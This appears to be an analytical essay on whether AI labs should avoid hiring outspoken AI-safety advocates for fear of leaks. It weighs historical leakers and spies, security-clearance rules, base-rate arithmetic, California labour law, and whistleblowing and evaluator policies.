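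Searching for public convictions would have been little use here, but his colleagues saw several warning signs. In the summer of 2022 they noticed him viewing secret material on spy satellites and intercepted phone calls. A month later he was reading it again and writing on a Post-it note. Investigators counted at least four such occasions up to January 2023. Some supervisors told him to shred his notes but did not tell the proper authorities, because they feared that security officials might "overreact".

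Jack Teixeira's superiors once offered to make him an analyst, which might have given him a legitimate reason to read classified information. He declined the training and kept looking at classified material, according to GBH's *The Discord Leaks documentary explores red flags Jack Teixeira's superiors ignored* (2023). His supervisors did not know that he was posting the material online, according to CBS News (2023), but they could have suspended his access because he kept reading secrets that his job did not require. The inspector general named unit members' intentional failure to report their concerns as a primary contributing factor to the leaks, according to Benjamin's *Air Force Inspector General Releases Report on Discord Leaks* (2023).

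### Three physicists and the atomic bomb

Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall worked on the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs. They separately gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb, which Soviet scientists copied for their first nuclear test in 1949. Both acted at least partly from conviction and had a political past that someone could have discovered.

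Fuchs had been a Communist Party activist in Germany and fled to Britain when the Nazis took power. British security officers had a report of his communism on file when they cleared him for nuclear research. He told a German communist leader that he had information of interest to Soviet intelligence, and he went on spying after Britain sent him to America. In his 1950 confession, he wrote that his father had taught him to follow his conscience, but that as a party activist he had come to believe party discipline should come first.

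Hall was the youngest physicist on the project. He was a communist and had been a labour organiser at Harvard, where he graduated at 18. In 1944, aged 19, he approached a Soviet representative in New York and offered his help. Both at the time and half a century later, he justified this on the grounds that it was dangerous for the United States to be the only country with the bomb.

Hall's reasoning counts against the argument that people who fear a technology will guard its secrets. He feared what one country might do with the bomb, so he gave the design to its rival. An AI researcher who feared that one company or government would control the most powerful models could reason the same way and leak model weights rather than evidence of danger. None of the known cases at AI companies looks like this.

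Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist on the British team, joined the Manhattan Project because he feared Hitler would get the bomb first. By his later account, he was shocked in March 1944 to hear General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Late that year he learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb programme, and he asked to leave. He agreed not to tell his colleagues why, and let them think he was worried about his wife in Poland. He is not known to have disclosed any secrets. After the war he campaigned openly against nuclear weapons, and in 1995 he shared the Nobel Peace Prize.

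When Rotblat asked to leave, security officers produced a file accusing him of planning to take the bomb's secrets to the Soviets. Rotblat said he showed that most of it was false, but he admitted that he had broken a security rule by meeting an acquaintance in Santa Fe about something unrelated to the project. If his account is right, the officers wrongly suspected a principled objector of spying, though their investigation did find a minor violation.

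Rotblat and Hall both worried about how the United States would use the bomb against the Soviet Union, but Rotblat resigned and kept quiet, while Hall became a spy. A security officer who knew about their fears could not have used them to predict which man would spy. Their politics might have helped, since Hall was a communist and Rotblat was not, but many of the world's leading scientists sympathised with the Soviet Union at the time, and fewer than one in a thousand of the project's employees spied for it. A rule against hiring anyone with communist ties would have kept out Fuchs and Hall, but also J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. Security officers knew about his communist friends and relatives, and most historians think he was never a spy.

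### What a screener could have found

| Person | Visible beforehand | To whom | Later conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snowden | Contempt for leakers in 2009; some criticism of government secrecy | Chat participants; forum readers, under a pseudonym | Gave NSA documents to journalists in 2013 |
| Winner | Hostility to Trump from October 2016 | Anyone | Mailed an NSA report to a news outlet in 2017 |
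| Teixeira | Reading secrets he did not need, from summer 2022 | Colleagues and supervisors | Posted hundreds of documents to an online group |
| Fuchs | Communist activism in Germany before he fled | Party members; British security officers | Passed bomb secrets to the Soviet Union until 1949 |
| Hall | Communism and labour organising at college | People who knew him there | Passed bomb secrets to the Soviet Union from 1944 |
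| Rotblat | No public opposition to the bomb; private objections in 1944 | His superiors | Resigned and kept the secrets |

Rejecting everyone with strong political opinions would have excluded Winner, Fuchs and Hall but not Teixeira, and might or might not have excluded Snowden. That is a better record than one would expect if convictions were unrelated to leaking. But these people are famous because they leaked, and, as with the insider databases, nobody knows how many of their colleagues held equally strong opinions and never leaked.

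### Do online records predict conduct at work?

Psychologists have tested whether recruiters can predict applicants' job performance from their social media, though this research did not measure leaking. For *Social Media for Selection?* (2016), Van Iddekinge, Lanivich and colleagues saved the Facebook profiles of 416 students who were looking for jobs or about to start looking. They asked 86 recruiters to rate about five profiles each, without seeing résumés, on how suitable the student seemed and on qualities such as integrity, dependability and intelligence. About a year later, they obtained performance ratings from the supervisors of 142 of the students.

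The recruiters' overall ratings did not predict performance. The correlations with supervisors' ratings ran from −0.13 to −0.04, so if anything the students who impressed recruiters did slightly worse. The correlations with wanting to quit or actually quitting were between −0.05 and 0.01. A short questionnaire about the students' confidence in their own abilities did predict performance, with a correlation of about 0.3.

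The score most relevant to an employer with secrets combined integrity, dependability, work ethic and maturity. Students who scored higher on it received somewhat lower performance ratings (a correlation of −0.18). This may be a fluke, because the researchers compared several scores with several measures of performance, but it doesn't support the idea that recruiters can recognise a trustworthy person from a profile.

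Later research by some of the same psychologists suggests one reason why. Recruiters gave lower ratings to people who posted their religious views, according to LSE Business Review (2020), but the ratings again did not correlate with later job performance. A more structured rating method did not appear to help. A manager who is embarrassed by talk of human extinction, or who shares the fear, could easily misjudge an employee in the same way.

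Other studies have been more encouraging. *Too early to call*, a review of this research, cites findings that judgments of LinkedIn profiles predicted who got jobs and promotions, and that profiles predicted productive hours. It also reports that profiles seem to reveal visible traits, such as extraversion, better than other traits. That makes them less useful for judging discretion, because people who keep secrets well don't post evidence of it.

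None of these studies measured leaking. A security officer looking for particular warning signs might do better than a recruiter forming a general impression, but leaks are harder to predict than poor performance because they are much rarer.

### How US vetting treats beliefs

The US government has had to decide how much weight to give beliefs when it grants millions of people access to secrets. Its current rules are in the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), known as SEAD 4, from the Security Executive Agent, the official who sets standards for security clearances. The guidelines cover 13 subjects, including foreign ties, debt, drugs and past handling of protected information. Officials weigh these subjects together and must resolve any doubt in favour of national security.

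In the clearance rules, beliefs come up mainly under Guideline A, which covers allegiance to the United States. It lists involvement in or advocacy of sabotage, espionage, treason, terrorism or sedition against the country, and sympathy with people who use violence or other illegal means to influence the government. Henderson (2019) describes it as concerned with unlawful speech or involvement in unlawful action. An essay arguing that AI may kill everyone, or that Congress should ban it, contains nothing on the list, but an essay praising people who attack officials to stop AI could count as sympathy with those who use violence to influence the government.

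The guidelines do not expressly protect lawful advocacy either. They prohibit discrimination based on race, religion, sex and several other characteristics, but not political opinion. An official uneasy about an outspoken applicant would therefore have some discretion, but would still have to connect that unease to one of the 13 subjects. The applicant would get no credit for seeming principled, because under Guideline A "there is no positive test for allegiance".

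An advocate is more likely to have trouble with Guideline L, on outside activities. It covers paid or voluntary service with any organisation or person that analyses, discusses or publishes material on defence, foreign affairs or "protected technology". A researcher who volunteers for an AI policy group might have to explain that work, because it could create a conflict of interest that leads to unauthorised disclosure. The concern can be resolved if a security office finds no conflict or the applicant gives up the activity.

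Officials may look at applicants' posts under the Security Executive Agent's *Collection, Use, and Retention of Publicly Available Social Media Information* (2016), or SEAD 5. They may collect only public material that bears on the guidelines, and only after the applicant has signed a consent form. They may not ask for passwords or send friend requests to get around privacy settings, and they may not reject anyone solely because of unverified posts. The checks are optional (ODNI, *DNI Clapper Signs New Policy on Social Media for Federal Background Investigations*, 2016).

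Winner's case would not have been easy to judge under these rules. Criticism of a president is not on the list of concerns. Her reply to Iran's foreign minister might have prompted questions under a clause about putting another country's interests above those of the United States, but that clause took effect on 8 June 2017, a few days after her arrest.

There is also little evidence that judging allegiance works. EASI Consult (2009), a contractor that reviewed an earlier version of the guidelines for the government, found no research showing how well evidence about allegiance predicts later security violations. Studies of known spies, including Herbig's, couldn't settle the question because they lacked the necessary comparison group. None of the 1,084 background investigations in one sample found a significant problem under Guideline A.

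Because there was so little direct evidence, the reviewers turned to research on other kinds of rule-breaking, such as speeding and cheating in exams. Two studies found that students who felt a moral obligation not to cheat were less likely to intend to cheat. This modestly supports asking applicants how they think about promises, though Snowden's remarks in 2009 show how much a person's views can change.

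The guidelines on conduct are more useful to an AI lab, which can borrow them. Guideline K covers attempts to view information a person does not need and careless habits that persist after a warning, a description that closely fits Teixeira. Guideline E covers breaking a client's confidence, releasing an employer's proprietary information and violating a written commitment to an employer. Suppose one applicant has published ten essays about extinction and kept every secret of a previous employer, while another has never mentioned AI risk but once posted screenshots of a former company's internal plans. Under these guidelines, only the second applicant's record would raise a concern.

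## How much a public record can tell an employer

Even if outspoken safety advocates commit more breaches, refusing to hire them could still be a poor decision. Hardly anyone commits a breach in any given year, so even at twice the usual risk, nearly all advocates would commit none.

### A lab with 20 breaches a year

In an invented example, a lab has 2,000 staff, 200 of whom hold strong public convictions about AI risk. Each year, 20 of the 2,000 commit one confidentiality breach each.

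Let p be the yearly probability that an employee without such a record commits a breach, and r the risk ratio. An employee with the record then has a probability of rp. The breaches in the two groups have to add up to 20:

1,800p + 200rp = 20, so p = 20 / (1,800 + 200r).

If 200 of a lab's 2,000 employees have strong public convictions about AI risk, the 2,000 commit 20 breaches in total, and conviction doubles the risk, then each of the 200 has about a 1.82% chance of committing a breach. Each of the other 1,800 has about a 0.91% chance (20/2,200). The 200 would commit about 3.6 breaches and the 1,800 about 16.4. If the lab excluded all 200, it would lose about 196 people who would not have committed a breach, and 82% of the breaches would still happen.

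With a ratio of 5, p falls to 20/2,800, or 0.71%, and the groups commit 12.9 and 7.1 breaches. With a ratio of 0.5, p is 20/1,900, or 1.05%, and the groups commit 18.9 and 1.1 breaches.

| Risk ratio | Breaches by the 200 | Breaches by the 1,800 | Blameless people excluded | Yearly breaches after replacing the 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 18.9 | 199 | 21.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 18 | 198 | 20 |
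| 2 | 3.6 | 16.4 | 196 | 18.2 |
| 5 | 7.1 | 12.9 | 193 | 14.3 |

The last column matters because the lab still has to fill the 200 jobs. If the replacements commit breaches at the same rate as the other 1,800, they add 1.8 a year when the ratio is 2, so replacing the 200 people prevents fewer than two breaches a year. When the ratio is 0.5, replacing them leads to one more breach a year than before.

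Most of the excluded people would be innocent, however large the ratio. Even if the 200 committed all 20 breaches, 180 of them would have done nothing wrong that year.

The risk adds up for employees who stay longer than a year. With a ratio of 2 and the same risk every year, about 17% of the advocates would commit at least one breach over ten years, compared with 9% of their colleagues. That is more worrying than the one-year figure, but about five in six advocates would still commit no breach in that time.

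### A stronger test that still failed

The same arithmetic applies to the US government's use of lie detectors. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) uses the example of a hypothetical population of 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies. The example assumes a polygraph accuracy of 0.90, higher than the research supported, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

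| How examiners set the test | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal employees who fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| To catch most spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 |
| To avoid false alarms | 2 | 8 | 39 |

When examiners set the polygraph test to catch most spies, someone who fails is about 21 times as likely to be a spy as someone who passes. This risk ratio is far higher than any in the invented lab, yet about 200 loyal people fail for every spy who fails. The Council concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate to rely on for screening federal employees.

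When the ratio is 5, the invented lab excludes 27 blameless people for each person who commits a breach. That is fewer than in the Council's example because breaches at the lab are ten times as common as spies are in that example. If only two employees a year committed a breach, the figure would be about 280.

The Council advised agencies that still used the polygraph to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further, never as grounds for action against an employee. It also warned that overconfidence in the test could lead agencies to relax other precautions. An AI lab that felt safe because it had hired no campaigners could relax its precautions in the same way. The Department of Energy later cut its polygraph screening from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

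### The petition as a denominator

The known cases at AI companies can't show which row of the first table is closest to the truth, because nobody has counted the safety advocates and other employees who committed no breach.

The Pacing the Frontier petition of 28 July 2026 could supply part of what is missing, because it lists people who took a public position before anyone knew what they would do next. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that becomes necessary. Korbak and colleagues put the number of signatories from OpenAI at 394. All three signed before OpenAI dismissed them.

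If all the allegations against the three are true, 3 of the 394 signatories, or 0.76%, committed a breach. Suppose that 5,000 OpenAI employees did not sign, which is another invented number. If 38 of them committed comparable breaches over the same period, the two groups' rates are equal. If four did, the signatories' rate is about 9.5 times as high as the non-signatories', and if 76 did, it is half as high. OpenAI has not said how many non-signatories committed such breaches. With only three cases, the signatories' true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 2.2%. If the allegations are false, no signatory is known to have committed a breach.

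Signing the petition is also weak evidence of strong conviction. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) copied the public list on the day the petition appeared, when it had 1,134 signatories, 330 of them from OpenAI. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, Anthropic's chief executive, recruiters, salespeople and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, whose job is to protect the company's secrets. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language, according to Axios (2026), so an OpenAI employee who signed was hardly defying the company. Only 70 signatories added a public comment. One, an OpenAI researcher, described a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Researchers could use such comments to identify signatories with stronger views, but they would then have even fewer people to study.

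A proper study would also need a count of breaches among all staff, made by someone who did not know who had signed. The company would have to search everyone's messages equally thoroughly, and the researchers would have to compare people with similar access and outside contacts.

In the invented lab, researchers would need about 125 breaches to have a good chance of telling a ratio of 2 from a ratio of 1. Collecting that many would also take six years, assuming the company catches every breach. A ratio of 5 would probably show up within about a year, so a large lab with good records might already be able to detect a very strong effect.

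### When one breach could be a disaster

An employer could reply that the severity of breaches matters more than their number. One stolen set of model weights might do more harm than a thousand careless remarks, and a lab that turns away a good researcher can usually find another.

The employer is right that the harm from breaches matters more than their number, but this does not automatically favour excluding advocates. Suppose the invented lab has 19 minor breaches a year, costing $1 million each, and one theft of weights every ten years, costing $1 billion. Suppose too that advocates are twice as likely as their colleagues to commit a minor breach but half as likely to steal weights. This could happen if they leak evidence of danger but guard dangerous technology. Each advocate would then commit almost twice as many breaches as a colleague, but the expected yearly cost would be about $44,000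 for each advocate and $61,000 for each colleague.

If advocates are instead twice as likely to steal weights, replacing one would save about $54,000 a year in expected losses. If a theft cost $100 billion, the saving would be about $4.5 million a year, which could justify turning away some very good researchers. Higher stakes make it more important to know whether advocates are more or less likely than others to commit serious breaches, but they aren't evidence either way. The known cases don't settle the question, since the thefts from AI companies seem to have been commercially motivated, but Theodore Hall spied partly out of fear.

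The employer's case is stronger for a single vacancy. If two applicants are equally good and only one has written about extinction, the lab loses little by choosing the other, even on a hunch. Most of the harm comes when many managers do this for years and applicants notice.

### What happens when applicants notice

If a lab were known to reject campaigners, people would start to hide their views. Of the petition's 1,134 early signatories, 267 signed anonymously, even though leaders of their own industry had signed by name. Their reasons are unknown, but such a policy would give everyone a reason to do the same. Anyone who took a job in order to leak would be especially careful to leave no public record of their views, so the remaining public advocates would disproportionately be people with no plans to leak.

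Staff could also stop raising concerns inside the company. Korbak and colleagues wrote that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak, and Wang posted that staff who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next, as Huo reported. The three have an interest in saying so, and OpenAI insists that it does not fire people for raising concerns. But if a company openly screened for worry about AI, its staff could conclude from the policy itself, without any rumours, that worry was bad for their careers. An engineer who then kept quiet about an alarming test result might harm the lab far more than a leak would.

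The losses would also fall heavily on a few teams. If 150 of the invented lab's 200 advocates work in a safety department of 250, excluding them would remove 60% of the department. With a ratio of 2, the lab would lose most of its safety expertise to prevent about two breaches a year. It could recruit researchers with no public opinions about safety, but many of those who know the subject best have published on it.

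### California's protection for political activity

This kind of screening might also be unlawful in California, where two sections of the Labor Code dating from 1937 limit employers' control over employees' politics. Section 1101 forbids any rule or policy that prevents employees from taking part in politics, or that controls or tends to control their political activities or affiliations (Public.law, *Labor Code section 1101*). Section 1102 forbids employers from threatening dismissal to make employees follow, or refrain from following, a course of political action (both sections are in Justia's *2009 California Labor Code* (2009)).

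These sections define political activity broadly, according to Legal Aid at Work's *Your Workplace Rights as a Political Protester*. Asking the US government to prepare for a slowdown looks like political activity under that definition. A lab that told employees to remove their names from the petition or lose their jobs would probably violate section 1102. An essay that estimates the chance of extinction is harder to classify, because it may be a forecast with no political demand.

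Both sections mention employees but not applicants, so a lab could argue that it may reject applicants for their politics. A lawyer for a rejected applicant might answer that a policy against hiring signatories also discourages current staff from signing, and so tends to control what they do. CalChamber's *Political Activity and Discrimination Protection*, written for employers, interprets the sections as prohibiting action against employees over their political beliefs and activities. SHRM, a professional association for human resources staff, calls California's laws on the subject vague and notes that the state's main employment discrimination statute does not specifically protect political beliefs. A lab that screened for such views would be taking a legal risk, though it is hard to say how large.

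Neither section would protect an activist who disclosed secrets. Legal Aid at Work adds that an employer may discipline or fire someone whose political activities significantly disrupt its business or their own duties. That exception applies to disruption the activities cause, so it would not obviously cover a manager's fear that a signatory might leak.

### Asking about secrets instead of beliefs

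A hiring manager can ask applicants directly how they treat confidential information. No published study appears to have tested whether the answers predict breaches, so the case for asking rests on reasoning.

Past conduct seems the most useful place to start. A former manager may know whether the applicant asked before sharing drafts, kept unpublished results private and owned up to mistakes. The interview also provides some evidence. When asked what they learned in their last job, a careless applicant may explain a former employer's unreleased training method instead of describing only the general problem. The interviewer should make clear that they don't want confidential details, to be fair to the applicant and to avoid receiving another company's trade secrets.

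References are limited because former employers may be unwilling to put criticism in writing and can't report a leak they never discovered. Even a fairly good check would mostly flag innocent people. If references raised concerns about 30% of those who would later commit a breach and 5% of those who would not, they would flag 6 of the 20 in the invented lab along with 99 others. That is much better than excluding the 200 advocates at a ratio of 2, but a flag would still be better grounds for a further conversation than for automatic rejection.

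Concrete dilemmas can show whether an applicant understands what to keep confidential and when to report a concern. The hiring manager might describe a friend at an outside evaluator who asks over dinner whether the new model did badly in its tests. Another dilemma might involve a boss who ignores a result that should have stopped a release under the company's published rules. A good answer to the second would mention people inside the company who could act and the authorities the law allows employees to report to. "I would never tell anyone" is a worse answer than it sounds, because it suggests that the applicant would stay silent about a real danger.

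Bocchiaro and Zimbardo found that what people say they would do differs widely from what they do under pressure. The dilemmas are therefore more useful for finding misunderstandings that training can fix than for predicting who is brave or loyal.

Some applicants have already explained in writing when they think disclosure is justified, as William Saunders did after the *Right to Warn* letter. A manager can ask them whether they still hold that view and how it fits the company's rules. It would be fairest to also ask applicants who have written nothing when they think disclosure is justified, since their views may be looser. The manager should not ask anyone to promise never to go to the authorities, because the law protects some of those reports.

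### Fewer people with access

Labs can also reduce breaches by limiting access, without judging anybody's opinions. If 500 of the invented lab's employees can copy the model weights, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stealing them in a given year, the chance of a theft is about 5% a year. Limiting access to 50 employees would lower that to about 0.5%. Replacing every public advocate would cut breaches by only 29%, even if the risk ratio were 5.

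Limiting access would slow some safety work, and researchers who study a model's internal workings may need its weights. But someone can usually test whether a model will help with a biological weapon by sending it questions, without being able to copy it. OpenAI's terms for subcontractors already allow it to require additional security checks before their staff can reach confidential data or its systems.

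### Written rules for outside evaluators

The dismissed researchers asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the company signed agreements with the outside assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November 2026. Some of the published terms are specific.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot in which OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends and can screen them for security problems, confidentiality problems and conflicts of interest. Fear of AI is not one of the listed grounds, though a suspicious manager might try to treat it as a conflict of interest. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information from its report, and Transluce may not publish results about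 internal-only models. The complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Apollo's agreement covers a situation closer to the October dismissals, in which an employee tells an evaluator something in conversation. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo cannot publish such information unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) followed a simpler rule, under which companies approved what non-public information METR could disclose.

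These rules mainly govern what evaluators publish. An employee in Korbak's position would still need to know which subjects he could discuss, with whom and on which apps, and who could approve an exception. People can also disagree about what written terms mean. Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* that Apollo's head of research complained in early December that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment as covering only one part of one model's training, and that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. But in this dispute two organisations are arguing openly about an agreement, and no individual employee has to guess what it allows at the risk of being fired.

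### Reporting channels that employees trust

In the experience of a journalist writing for Transformer, whistleblowers usually go to the media only after raising a concern informally and then getting nowhere through an official channel. Journalists don't hear from people whose employers resolved their complaints, so this doesn't show how often official channels work. But it suggests that a lab can prevent some leaks by dealing with the concern.

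OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, gives staff an anonymous reporting line. The compliance team reviews safety concerns with experts and can pass them to senior leaders or the board's safety committee. Employees may also report to outside authorities, including Congress and California's Attorney General, without telling the company. The policy lists leaks to the media, mishandling restricted data and unauthorised use of alternative communication channels as misconduct. Staff therefore had those rules in writing almost nine months before the October dismissals.

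A worried researcher might still find the process unsatisfying. When someone reports a safety concern, the review is meant to determine whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. If the chief executive has all the facts and decides to release a model anyway, the review could end there. The policy states that staff in the European Union may be protected if they go public in limited circumstances, such as when earlier reports led to no appropriate action, but it contains no equivalent statement for American staff.

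AIWI, a group that campaigns for better whistleblowing policies at AI companies, sent OpenAI detailed criticism of its 2024 policy. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the new version the most comprehensive at any frontier AI company. AIWI was less impressed by the policy that Anthropic published in December 2025, which it described as partial in the title of its assessment, *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). That policy covers suspected failures to comply with Anthropic's own safety framework, so an employee who thought the framework itself was too weak could not use the policy to report that concern.

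AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees do not know, understand or trust their company's policy, which limits how much even a good policy can help. Its founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that he wanted companies to publish statistics on how often staff use internal channels and what happens to their reports. Employees could then see whether reporting a concern changes anything. If labs also published yearly counts of confirmed breaches, with the type of job and the kind of information involved, outsiders would at least have a base rate.
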